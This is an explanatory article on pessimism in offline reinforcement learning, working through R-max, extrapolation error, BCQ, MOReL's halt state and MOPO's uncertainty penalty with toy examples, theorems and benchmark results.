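# Pessimism toward unfamiliar states in offline reinforcement learning

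## Why do unfamiliar states mislead an agent that learns from a fixed dataset?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by collecting rewards. Usually it acts, observes the result and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the agent can't experiment. It has to learn a good way of acting from a fixed dataset of past interaction, recorded while someone or something else was in control. Pessimism is a cautious rule for doing this, in which the agent values each option below its best estimate and deducts more where it has less data.

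People accept this handicap mostly because the agent would otherwise experiment on other people. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as examples. In these settings, the patient, user or student is part of the environment, and accurate simulators are hard to build. An agent's early experiments could do real harm, a risk that learning from logs of normal operation avoids.

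### A warehouse with ten doors

The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (the probability of each next state given the current state and action), a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

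Suppose a delivery robot starts at a warehouse dock, where its only action is to drive into a hall with ten doors. Going through each door is a separate action. The doors lead to corridors, and somewhere along them the robot makes deliveries and earns rewards. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "in the hall, take door 3". With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 10 that is a hundred steps away counts for about 3.7 now.

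The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows a given policy afterwards. Say that each of the ten doors is truly worth 5. Driving in from the dock earns nothing by itself, so its Q-value is 0.99 × 5, or 4.95. That small calculation is a Bellman backup: it sets a Q-value to the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning, the algorithm behind much of this field, repeats the backup with the best available action at the next state:

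$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is any action the agent could take in s′. When there are too many states to store the Q-values in a table, a neural network represents them instead. The network estimates values for state-action pairs missing from the dataset by generalising from the pairs in it, and most of the problems start with these estimates.

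The dataset is a list of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The policy or mixture of policies that produced them is called the behaviour policy. In the warehouse, a human driver steered the robot for a year. He nearly always took door 1, occasionally another door, and never door 7, so the dataset covers the hall and door 1 very well and door 7 not at all. A state or action is unfamiliar when the dataset has too little data on it to estimate its outcome reliably. The terms "unknown" and "out-of-distribution" are also used in papers.

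### What an exploring agent does about door 7

An agent that can still act can learn what is behind door 7 by going through it. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) turned this idea into an algorithm with a guarantee, *R-max*. They wrote it for games against an opponent, but it is easier to follow in a Markov decision process, which is the special case where the opponent has only one move.

In R-max, the agent keeps a model of the environment in which every state-action pair is either known or unknown. All pairs start as unknown. In the model, an unknown pair gives the largest possible reward, Rmax, and leads to a fictitious extra state that keeps giving Rmax. The agent computes the best plan for the next T steps in this model, carries it out, and records what happens. Once a pair has enough visits, the agent marks it as known, replaces its fictitious outcome with the observed frequencies, and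 plans again.

The argument for why this works is short. The fiction only ever raises rewards, so the plan's value in the model is at least as high as the best value achievable in reality. Where the known pairs are modelled correctly, the plan's real return can fall short of its modelled return only on runs that touch an unknown pair. The shortfall is therefore at most Rmax times the probability of touching one. If that probability is small, the agent is already earning nearly the optimum. If it is large, the agent will soon collect data it lacks. Brafman and Tennenholtz state this as a lemma: for any α between 0 and 1, either the average reward over T steps comes within α of the optimum, or the agent tries an unknown pair with probability at least α/Rmax. There are only finitely many pairs to learn about, so the second case runs out. With high probability the agent earns near-optimal reward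 within a number of steps that is polynomial in the size of the problem. (Polynomial need not mean small. For 5 states, a horizon of 10 steps, a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula for "enough visits" demands at least eight billion per pair.)

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) gives a full description of E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), the predecessor of R-max. E3 classifies states, rather than state-action pairs, as known or unknown. A state becomes known when the agent has tried every action there often enough. The agent's model contains the known states plus one absorbing state, which it can't leave and which represents all the unknown states. The agent computes two plans with this model. In the exploration plan, the absorbing state gives a reward of Rmax and all other states give 0, so the agent tries to reach an unknown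 state as quickly as possible. In the exploitation plan, the absorbing state gives 0, the lowest reward the setting allows, so the agent has no reason to go there. The agent follows the exploitation plan if that plan is good enough, and explores otherwise.

R-max combines the two plans into one. But the exploitation plan is already pessimistic, since Kearns and Singh prove that a policy's return on the reduced map never exceeds its return in the real environment. The halt state in later offline planners serves much the same purpose.

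If R-max has only the driver's log and no robot, it cannot collect new visits. Door 7 is unknown, so the model assigns it the maximum reward and the best plan goes through it. Because no visits are added, door 7 stays unknown and planning again produces the same plan. The lemma still holds: the agent either earns nearly the optimum or reaches something unknown. But reaching something unknown no longer helps, because the agent learns nothing from it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) explains the difference in terms of coverage, meaning how well the data represent what a policy would do. An online agent creates its own coverage by exploring, while an offline agent cannot improve the coverage it inherits from the behaviour policy.

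### How honest errors turn into high values

Like R-max, ordinary Q-learning overvalues unfamiliar states when it learns from a fixed dataset, even though it isn't deliberately optimistic.

Suppose first that the driver had taken every door a few times. Each door's true value is 5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. No single estimate is biased upward, but the backup uses the largest of the ten, which averages about 8.1. The Q-value for driving in from the dock then comes out at about 8.0, when its true value is 4.95. The backup has carried roughly 3 points of error one step back, to a state with only one action.

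This is the maximisation bias, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the same spread of error from a state to the states that lead to it. The error accumulates with each step back. If the robot had to cross ten such halls in a row, each with ten equally good doors leading to the next hall and fresh errors of the same size, it would overestimate the value of the first hall by about 29 points.

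The overestimate does not depend on the errors following a bell curve. A theorem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) covers any errors that sum to zero and have a mean square C above zero, provided that the m actions are equally good. The largest estimate then exceeds the truth by at least √(C/(m−1)). For ten doors and C = 4, that minimum is 0.67, and it occurs only when nine estimates are too high by 0.67 and the tenth is too low by 6.

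Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, one to pick the action and the other to supply its value, so an overestimate in the first set does not automatically enter the backup. *Deep Double Q-learning* describes Double DQN, the most common version with neural networks, as only a partial remedy for overestimation. In offline learning, both networks train on the same log, so they can easily err in the same direction about a state or action missing from it.

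If the driver favours door 1 again, thousands of trips bring its estimate to almost exactly 5, while the other nine estimates keep their standard deviation of 2. The largest of the ten still averages about 8.0, and the robot picks door 1 only if the other nine errors are all negative, which happens one time in 512. So an agent that picks the highest of several estimates of unequal accuracy will mostly pick an inaccurate one. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes a version of this problem called spurious correlation, in which a poorly covered option looks good by chance and misleads the learner. Jin, Yang and Wang find it even in problems with one state and no later steps, where no backup is involved.

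Online, a robot that expects a return of 8 from door 7 goes through it, gets about 5, and lowers its estimate. Next time it tries whichever door now looks best. After some trips, no remaining overestimate is high enough to affect its choice. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, remark that such errors may even help an online agent, because they lead it to collect data where its estimates are poor. Offline, the robot never makes the trip that would correct its estimate. Longer training doesn't correct it either, because each pass reuses the same transitions and carries the error back to earlier states. The lower confidence bound, which Jin and colleagues analyse, addresses this by subtracting the bonus that exploring agents add to poorly known options.

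Unlike the doors discussed so far, door 7 has no records, so its value depends on how the agent stores Q-values. Fujimoto and colleagues showed that if the agent uses a table, Q-learning on a fixed dataset converges to the optimal values of an invented Markov decision process. In this process, recorded state-action pairs follow the frequencies in the data, and each unrecorded pair ends the episode with a reward equal to its initial Q-value. If the initial values are high, the agent is optimistic about unrecorded pairs, as in R-max, but can't try them to correct its estimates. If they are zero and rewards are positive, door 7 looks worthless, and the robot is pessimistic without being designed to be.

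A neural network has no such fixed entry, so its value for door 7 shifts whenever training adjusts the weights to fit doors 1 and 2. The problem can occur even with good data, as Fujimoto and colleagues show with an example that has two states and two actions. The only reward is 1 for taking action A in the first state. The dataset holds two transitions, both optimal. The agent takes action A in the first state, then action B in the second, which leads back to the first. The example uses kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method that averages over similar records. Because each action has only one record, the method gives the action the same value in both states. At a discount of 0.99, that value is 50.25 for action A and 49.75 for action B. Both values are correct for the recorded state-action pairs, but the resulting policy takes action A everywhere, including in the second state,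 where it earns no reward.

Fujimoto and colleagues call this general problem extrapolation error and name three causes. First, the dataset may contain no data near the state-action pair being evaluated. Second, when outcomes are random, a finite sample gives the wrong transition probabilities. Third, a network fits the most common state-action pairs in the dataset best, and the new policy may choose different ones.

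### The experiments of 2019

Many later authors trace the problem to that 2019 conference paper. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) still describes the difficulty in the same terms, with training having to evaluate Q-values at state-action pairs absent from the data and then maximising over them.

Fujimoto and colleagues mainly tested DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), then a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques. DDPG trains one network to estimate Q-values and a second to output the action with the highest estimated Q-value. The tasks involved controlling simulated walking and hopping robots named Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The researchers trained a DDPG agent on fixed data for a million steps, with five random seeds, and compared it with the agent that had produced the data.

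The experiments used three kinds of dataset. For the first, a DDPG agent trained for a million steps with heavy random noise on its actions (standard deviation 0.5), meant to give broad coverage, and a new agent learned from everything in its memory. For the second, two agents trained at the same time from the same growing memory, but only one of them acted, with mild noise (standard deviation 0.1). The third held a million transitions from a fully trained expert.

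The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases. The side-by-side comparison is the most informative, because both agents ran the same algorithm on the same data, yet the passive one did worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while the acting agent's stayed stable. The difference was that the acting agent's choices determined the data. When it overrated an action, it took that action, and the disappointing result went into the shared memory, but when the passive agent overrated a different action, neither agent took it. When trained on the expert's data, the offline agent quickly learned to take actions that the expert had not taken. Its value estimates for those actions rose sharply, and it failed to learn the task. Expert data contain few bad actions, so they offer little evidence against them.

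The experiments on three simulated bodies used only a few seeds, so they would not settle much alone. They also used continuous actions, which make the problem harder because no dataset can sample all of them. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same pattern in Atari games, where the actions are a handful of joystick moves. With data from a single behaviour policy, the existing algorithms did worse than that policy and worse than an ordinary online agent.

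On two toy problems, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, DDPG learned successfully from only 5,000 steps of purely random behaviour. The state and action spaces in these problems are so small that random motion covers them. An agent can therefore learn from data it did not collect, and the failures are associated with thin coverage.

Fujimoto and colleagues also proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset and lets the agent choose only among these, with small adjustments. BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every dataset they tried. In a side experiment more relevant to pessimism, they trained ensembles of 4 and 10 networks on the expert's Hopper data and had the policy pick the actions on which the networks disagreed least. The value estimates became stable, but the policy still did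 not keep to the expert's actions, and it performed worse than BCQ. At those ensemble sizes, disagreement among the networks was useful for detecting wild value estimates but did not reliably indicate which actions the data contained.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

The discussion so far has mostly concerned unfamiliar actions, which arise at a different point from unfamiliar states. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, frames the subject as answering "what if" questions and traces the mismatch between the data and those questions to two sources. A new policy visits different states, and maximisation selects different actions.

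In the backup, s and s′ both come from the dataset, and only a′ can come from outside it. When the agent updates the value of driving in from the dock, for example, the next state is the hall, where the driver was every day. So throughout training, an agent that learns Q-values directly from recorded transitions evaluates unfamiliar actions in recorded states. It estimates the value of taking door 7 from the hall, but never the value of an action in the cold store behind door 7, because no transition in the log ends there.

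Unfamiliar states arise in two other ways. Some methods first learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from a state and an action, and then train the policy on rollouts, which are sequences of imagined steps. A rollout can pass through door 7 at its first step and spend the next ten in a cold store that the model has made up. Unfamiliar states also arise when the finished policy runs in the real warehouse, where one odd choice or a forklift in the way can put the robot somewhere the driver never went. The network will still output Q-values there, and the robot will still act on the highest, though no training step evaluated that place.

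A method can therefore handle unfamiliar actions thoroughly and still do nothing about unfamiliar states. If training lowers the value of door 7 enough, the robot will not choose that door from the hall. But if the robot ends up in the cold store, its behaviour there still depends on how its training happens to generalise.

In one special case, avoiding unfamiliar actions is enough to avoid unfamiliar states. Fujimoto and colleagues consider environments without randomness and datasets in which every recorded next state, unless it ends the episode, also appears as a state in which an action was taken. An agent that starts in a recorded state and takes only the actions recorded for each state will then reach only recorded states, so the data suffice to evaluate its policy without extrapolation error. In a random environment, however, a recorded action can lead to an unrecorded state. Door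 1 may open onto a flooded corridor even if it led to the same dry one on every trip in the log.

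## How does a halt state turn R-max into a cautious planner?

A planner can avoid rollouts that reach unfamiliar states in a dynamics model by giving those routes a low value. R-max does the opposite, using a fictitious state that always gives the maximum reward. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), short for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning, uses a similar fictitious state, called HALT, but gives it a very low reward.

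The reversal guards against a problem that Kidambi and colleagues call model exploitation. A planner searches for the policy with the highest predicted return, so it tends to favor policies whose returns the model overestimates. Kidambi and colleagues cite a 2012 analysis by Ross and Bagnell, which showed that learning a model from a fixed dataset and planning in it without safeguards can produce a policy arbitrarily far from optimal.

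In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) sorts offline methods by whether they constrain the policy, the value function or the model. BCQ constrains the policy by limiting the agent to actions like those in the dataset. MOReL constrains the model and leaves the policy free, so a warehouse robot can drive differently from the human driver it replaced wherever the model is reliable.

### Building the altered problem

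MOReL starts by fitting a dynamics model to the dataset. The reward function is assumed to be known, though the agent could learn that from data too. Next comes a detector that labels each state-action pair as known or unknown. Definition 1 in the paper sets the standard for it:

$$U^{\alpha}(s,a)=\begin{cases}\text{known} & \text{if the agent can guarantee } D_{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot|s,a),\,P(\cdot|s,a)\big)\le\alpha\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

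P gives the true probabilities of the next state, and P̂ gives the model's estimates. D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a corridor is blocked 30% of the time and the model predicts 35%, the distance is 0.05. The designer picks the tolerance α.

The definition requires a guarantee, so a pair can be unknown even if the model predicts it perfectly. A pair can also be known without appearing in the dataset. If the driver took a bend at 1.2 and 1.4 metres per second, a good model may be trustworthy at 1.3. Kidambi and colleagues expect the known region to grow with more data near a given pair and with better representations, such as ones based on physics.

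Definition 2 then describes the altered problem, which they call a pessimistic Markov decision process. It has all the original states and actions, plus HALT, and changes the transitions and rewards as follows:

$$\hat P_p(\text{HALT}\mid s,a)=1\quad\text{whenever } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s \text{ is HALT itself}$$

$$r_p(\text{HALT},a)=-\kappa\quad\text{for every action } a$$

An unknown state-action pair always leads to HALT, HALT leads only to itself, and every step there carries a penalty of κ. Known pairs follow the learned model P̂, and every pair outside HALT, known or unknown, keeps its ordinary reward r(s, a). The last stage is ordinary planning in this altered problem, using any planning method. The planner can optionally start from a policy that imitates the behaviour policy.

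### A room with one door

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent is in a room with a door. Staying put gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and the dataset covers this well. Staying forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. Going through the door gives 0 on the first step, and the dataset has no record of what happens next.

R-max, adapted to discounted rewards, treats the door as paying 1 now and 1 on every later step. That makes it worth 10, so the agent takes it. In MOReL with a penalty κ of 1, the door pays its own reward of 0 and then leads to HALT, which is worth −1/(1 − 0.9), or −10. Discounted by one step, the door is worth −9, and the agent stays. (At one point Kidambi and colleagues describe the unknown pair itself as paying −κ, which would make the door worth −10. The formal definition, used here, charges the penalty from the next step on.)

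If the door leads to a reward of 1 forever, going through it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a cautious agent ends up 4 worse off than one that planned like R-max. If the door leads to −1 forever, going through it is worth −9, and the agent that planned like R-max ends up 14 worse off than the cautious one.

The exact penalty doesn't affect this choice, because the agent stays whenever HALT's reward is below about 0.56 a step. It does matter when an action only might lead somewhere unknown. Suppose the room has a treadmill that gives a reward of 1 a step but has a 10% chance, at each step, of throwing the agent into a part of the building with no data, where every action is unknown and gives a reward of 0. If HALT's reward is 0, running for ever is worth about 5.3, so the agent gets on. If HALT's reward is −1, running is worth only 1, and the agent stays put. A halt state therefore makes risky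 actions less valuable without forbidding them, and a planner will accept some risk of reaching unknown territory if the reward is high enough. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) proves that the policies of certain methods, including MOReL, have only a small chance of leaving the data, but the proof requires enough pessimism and a dataset that covers the best policy.

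The designer sets this attitude to risk before the agent acts. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises MOReL for setting it through a single penalty. In that paper's experiments, agents kept learning online after offline training. Pessimistic policies did best when the task stayed the same, and optimistic ones when it changed.

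The halt reward also has to be low compared with the other rewards in the task. Kearns and Singh could use 0 in their exploitation plan because they assumed that no reward is negative. If staying in the room paid −0.5 a step, it would be worth −5, and the agent would go through the door to reach a halt state worth 0. The same applies to newer methods that cut rollouts short. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, end a rollout when a learned score marks the predicted next state as implausible, and count everything after that point as 0. They also subtract a penalty for disagreement among their models, but the cut-off alone is pessimistic only where continuing would have been worth more than 0.

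HALT exists only in the planner's version of the environment, so the real agent won't halt if someone pushes it through the door. If every action on the other side is unknown, they all lead to HALT in the altered problem, and the planner can rank them only by their immediate reward.

### What the theorems guarantee

Write J(π, M) for the expected discounted return of a policy π in the real environment M, and J(π, M̂ₚ) for its return in the altered problem. With the penalty κ equal to the largest possible reward Rmax, Theorem 1 gives an upper and a lower limit for every policy:

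$$J(\pi,\hat M_p)\;\le\; J(\pi,M)+\epsilon$$

$$J(\pi,\hat M_p)\;\ge\; J(\pi,M)-\epsilon-\frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \epsilon=\frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(\rho_0,\hat\rho_0)+\frac{2\gamma R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

The quantity ε combines the model's errors. Its first part comes from the difference between the true distribution of starting states, ρ₀, and the learned one, and its second part comes from the tolerance α. T is the hitting time, the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment, and is infinite if the policy never reaches one.

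The hitting time appears only in the lower bound, so MOReL can badly undervalue a policy that enters unknown states, but it can't overvalue any policy by more than ε.

To prove this, Kidambi and colleagues introduce an intermediate problem that has a halt state but uses the true transition probabilities for known pairs. They first compare it with the altered problem by running the same policy in both. On known pairs, the two runs can be made to agree at each step with probability at least 1 − α, and once they diverge, their rewards differ by at most 2Rmax per step. Summing the discounted differences gives the α part of ε. They then compare the intermediate problem with reality. These two match until the policy first takes an unknown pair. In the worst case, the return from then on is −Rmax/(1 − γ) in HALT and +Rmax/(1 − γ) in reality. Discounting that difference by γ to the power T gives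 the hitting-time term.

The α part grows quickly with the planning horizon. In the room it is 180α, so a tolerance of 0.01 adds 1.8. At a discount factor of 0.99 it is 19,800α, and the same tolerance adds 198, almost the entire gap of 200 between the best and worst possible returns. For long tasks, the guarantee is useful only if the model is extremely accurate.

Corollary 2 turns the theorem into a limit on what MOReL can lose against the best policy, π\*. If the planner's result is within ε_π of the best plan for the altered problem, then

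$$J(\pi^*,M)-J(\pi_{out},M)\;\le\;\epsilon_\pi+2\epsilon+\frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T^*}\big]$$

where π_out is MOReL's policy and T\* is the hitting time of the best policy. Model error counts twice because MOReL may overvalue its own policy and undervalue the best one.

In the room, if the model of staying put is exact, only the last term remains. The best policy goes through the door at once, so T\* is 0 and γ to the power T\* is 1. The corollary's bound on the loss is then 2/(1 − 0.9), or 20. The actual loss is 4, but 20 is the whole difference between the best and worst possible returns, so the bound guarantees nothing here. It becomes informative when the best policy stays among known pairs for longer. If the policy first reached an unknown pair after 10 steps, the term would fall to about 7, and after 50 steps to about 0.1.

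Other analyses measure the share of discounted time that the best policy spends on unknown pairs. This counts every unknown step, while the hitting time depends only on the first. If everything beyond the door is unknown, the best policy spends all its time on unknown pairs, and the corresponding limit is 200, ten times the largest possible loss.

MOReL also shows, in Lemma 3, that given enough independent trajectories, its policy is with high probability at least as good as the behaviour policy, apart from the planner's error and a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. With that much data, every state-action pair that the behaviour policy visits becomes known, so that policy never reaches HALT, and the planner can always choose something like it. The number of trajectories needed grows with the inverse square of the frequency of the rarest pair that the behaviour policy visits. The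 lemma therefore fits problems with a finite list of states better than robots with continuous positions and speeds, where there is no smallest positive probability of visiting an exact state.

### A loss that no offline method can avoid

A cleverer method can't remove the loss from missing data. For any discount factor of at least 0.95, and any coverage gap δ up to (1 − γ)/log(1/(1 − γ)), Proposition 4 describes an environment where the best policy spends at most a share δ of its discounted time on pairs missing from the dataset. Every policy learned from that dataset alone still loses at least

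$$\frac{R_{max}}{4(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$$

The environment is a chain of states with three actions in each and a reward only at the far end. The log records which action leads from the first state to the second, and the reward in the last state. It doesn't record which action leads forward from each state in between, and the time needed to get through by guessing grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

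With unlimited data, MOReL's upper bound on the loss is 2Rmax·δ/(1 − γ)², which exceeds this lower bound by a factor of 8 log(1/(1 − γ)). Kidambi and colleagues therefore call MOReL nearly minimax optimal, meaning that no offline method can have a much better worst case. The factor is about 24 at a discount of 0.95, so the match is in how the loss grows with the coverage gap and the horizon. The exact constants are less reliable, because in the chain as printed the best policy's visits to missing pairs total roughly five to ten times δ.

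The proposition doesn't cover a discount factor of 0.9, but the room example shows the same thing. The dataset is identical whether the door leads to a reward of 1 for ever or −1 for ever. An agent that stays risks losing 4, and one that goes through risks losing 14. Going through with probability 2/9 limits the expected loss to 3.1 in both cases, the lowest worst-case loss any rule can achieve. MOReL's worst-case loss is 4, so most of it comes from the missing record.

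### Four networks in place of a guarantee

No one can check Definition 1 in practice, since that would require the true transition probabilities. The working version of MOReL uses disagreement instead. Kidambi and colleagues train four neural networks on the same data, with different starting weights and different orderings of the examples. Each predicts how the state will change. For any pair, the detector takes the largest distance between two of the four predictions:

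$$\text{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\,\big\|f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\big\|_2$$

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the pair counts as unknown. Kidambi and colleagues set the threshold to the mean disagreement over all pairs in the dataset plus β standard deviations. They try β in steps of 5, from 0 up to the value where the threshold equals the largest disagreement in the dataset. At lower values of β, the detector marks some recorded pairs as unknown too.

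When a rollout reaches an unknown state-action pair, the program ends the rollout and gives it one large negative reward instead of an endless series of penalties. That reward is the lowest reward in the dataset minus 30, 50, 100 or 200, depending on the task. For Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, the amount subtracted is 50.

This detector is reasonable, but the theorems don't apply to it. Four networks can agree and all be wrong, and Fujimoto and colleagues had already found that disagreement in small ensembles of Q-networks was a poor guide to which actions the data contained. Total variation distance is also awkward for these tasks. In a deterministic simulator, the true next state is a single point, but MOReL's networks predict a bell curve. Any such curve, however narrow and well centred, has a total variation distance of 1 from the truth. Read literally, Definition 1 would label every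 pair unknown for any α below 1.

The threshold also treats a pair just below it as fully reliable and one just above it as entirely unreliable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with MOPO, a method developed at the same time, which subtracts from each imagined reward a penalty that grows with the model's uncertainty. Later work on states that rollouts reach only at their last step disputes whether such penalties correct for model error.

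### The results of 2020

Kidambi and colleagues tested MOReL on four simulated robots: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant. For each robot, they built five datasets of a million steps each. One dataset came entirely from a partly trained policy. In each of the others, 40% came from that policy, 40% from a noisier version of it and 20% from random behaviour. MOReL had the best average score in 12 of the 20 combinations of robot and dataset. The strongest competing method, a variant of BRAC, which penalises departures from the behaviour policy, was best in 5.

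| Task | Settings where MOReL scored best (of 5) | Return of the partly trained policy | MOReL on that policy's data | MOReL on random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 5 | 1202 | 3642 | 2354 |
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 4206 | 6028 | 2698 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 1439 | 3709 | 1290 |
| Ant | 5 | 1241 | 3663 | 1001 |

MOReL's wins are very uneven across the tasks. Kidambi and colleagues copied the competitors' scores from an earlier paper without rerunning the methods. If anything, this favoured the competitors, because that paper tuned its settings separately for each random seed, while MOReL used the same settings for all five seeds.

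The last two columns come from datasets of equal size, and MOReL did far better with data from the partly trained policy. This fits the theorems, because random actions rarely reach the states that a good gait passes through. Despite its pessimism, MOReL did more than imitate the policies that collected its data. It tripled the partly trained Hopper policy's return when it learned from that policy's data, and nearly doubled it even when it learned from random data.

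On D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, MOReL averaged 64.4 over twelve datasets. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the Q-values of actions outside the data and uses no dynamics model, averaged 54.9, and MOPO averaged 36.6. MOReL's lead over CQL came entirely from four datasets, the random and "medium-replay" ones for Hopper and Walker2d. The medium-replay sets hold everything an agent recorded while training to a moderate skill level. On the other eight datasets, CQL was slightly ahead overall. A plausible reading is that a model helps most when the data are varied and mostly poor, because such data contain little behavior worth copying but still show how the body moves. These scores date from 2020, and later model-based work, such as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*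 (2025), uses no explicit penalty.

The most direct test of the halt state compared MOReL with the same kind of planner without one, using data from the partly trained policy. The planner without a halt state learned well at first and often matched the best methods that used no model. But after a few hundred rounds of improvement, its real return fell sharply on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which suggests that it had begun to exploit the model's errors. MOReL's return kept rising almost steadily. Although the two planners reached similar peaks, the later decline matters offline because someone with only a dataset can't see when the real return starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

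Kidambi and colleagues also compared each policy's value in the altered problem with its real return during training. The planned value tracked the real return closely and never substantially exceeded it, as the upper limit in Theorem 1 would predict. This would give an engineer a cautious forecast before the first real run. The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Kidambi and colleagues chose MOReL's settings by running policies in the real environment, as earlier papers had done. They didn't train on those runs, but the runs could have led them to reject thresholds and penalties that made the planned values too high.

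*Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022), which compared MOReL with three other methods on a physical robot, reports this difficulty with tuning. In ordinary supervised learning, an engineer can choose settings by checking predictions on held-back data, but the only way to find out how well a robot's policy performs is to run it on the robot.

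## What does the penalty in model-based methods correct?

MOReL ends an imagined rollout at the first unfamiliar step. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let the rollout continue but charge for the doubt. Their method, whose name stands for Model-based Offline Policy Optimization, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every imagined step:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u(s, a) estimates the dynamics model's error at that step, and λ converts the error into lost reward. Such penalties are usually said to stop an agent from exploiting errors in its model. But when researchers gave this kind of agent an error-free model, it failed on most of the tasks they tried.

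### Why the penalised return is a lower bound

Yu and colleagues compare a policy's return in the model with its return in reality by switching one step at a time. Suppose the policy runs in the model for some number of steps and in reality after that. Making the imagined part one step longer replaces a single real transition with a modelled one. The return changes only because the policy may continue from a different state. The expected change in value is

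$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

where V^π(s′) is the real return that the policy would earn from s′ onwards. Adding up the changes over all steps gives the whole gap between model and reality:

$$J(\pi,\hat M)-J(\pi,M)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t+1}G(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The expectation is over rollouts in the model. G can't be computed because it depends on values in the real environment, but an upper bound on |G| is enough to set the penalty. Subtracting a penalty of at least γ|G| from the reward at every model step ensures that no policy's penalised return exceeds its real return.

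In the room with one door, rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.9, so values lie between −10 and 10. A total variation distance of 0.05 between model and reality can shift the expected value of the next state by at most 0.05 × 20, or 1. Discounting reduces this to 0.9, which is the penalty required. If u limits the total variation distance, λ is therefore 18. The formula that Yu and colleagues print gives 9, which is enough when rewards are never negative, but λ must be twice as large when rewards can have either sign. At a discount factor of 0.99, λ would be 198. According to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), reviewers mentioned that the bound is loose.

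The main theorem says that MOPO's policy π̂ satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi,M)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\big\{J(\pi,M)-2\lambda\,\epsilon_u(\pi)\big\}$$

where ε_u(π) is the discounted total of u along the policy's imagined rollouts. The total counts twice because the penalty lowers a policy's value and the model may already have undervalued it by as much. The behaviour policy should have a small total, since the model learned from its data, so MOPO should do about as well as that policy or better.

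All this assumes that u is never smaller than the true error. In the practical version, each of several networks predicts a normal distribution over the next state, and u is the largest spread among their predictions. The spread is meant to measure randomness in the environment, but the simulated robots move without randomness, so it is at best an indirect sign of uncertainty from lack of data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has no guarantee, and they choose λ by trial and error.

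### A gradual penalty compared with a hard halt

*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) gives formulas for MOReL and MOPO that both subtract a penalty from the reward. MOReL uses a fixed penalty, while MOPO's varies continuously. The formulas leave out that MOReL also stops the rollout.

Suppose the room has a second door, which opens onto a short passage that the dataset covers poorly. The passage leads to a well-covered hall where the reward is 1 per step, so the hall is worth 10. The model predicts that crossing the passage takes one step and gives no reward. If MOReL's detector marks the crossing as unknown, crossing is worth −9 and the agent stays in the room, where its return is 5. Under MOPO, crossing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 18u, so the agent crosses whenever u is below about 0.22. A cautious person would use the same threshold, because if the crossing fails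 22% of the time and failure brings the worst possible return, the true value of crossing is 5, the same as staying.

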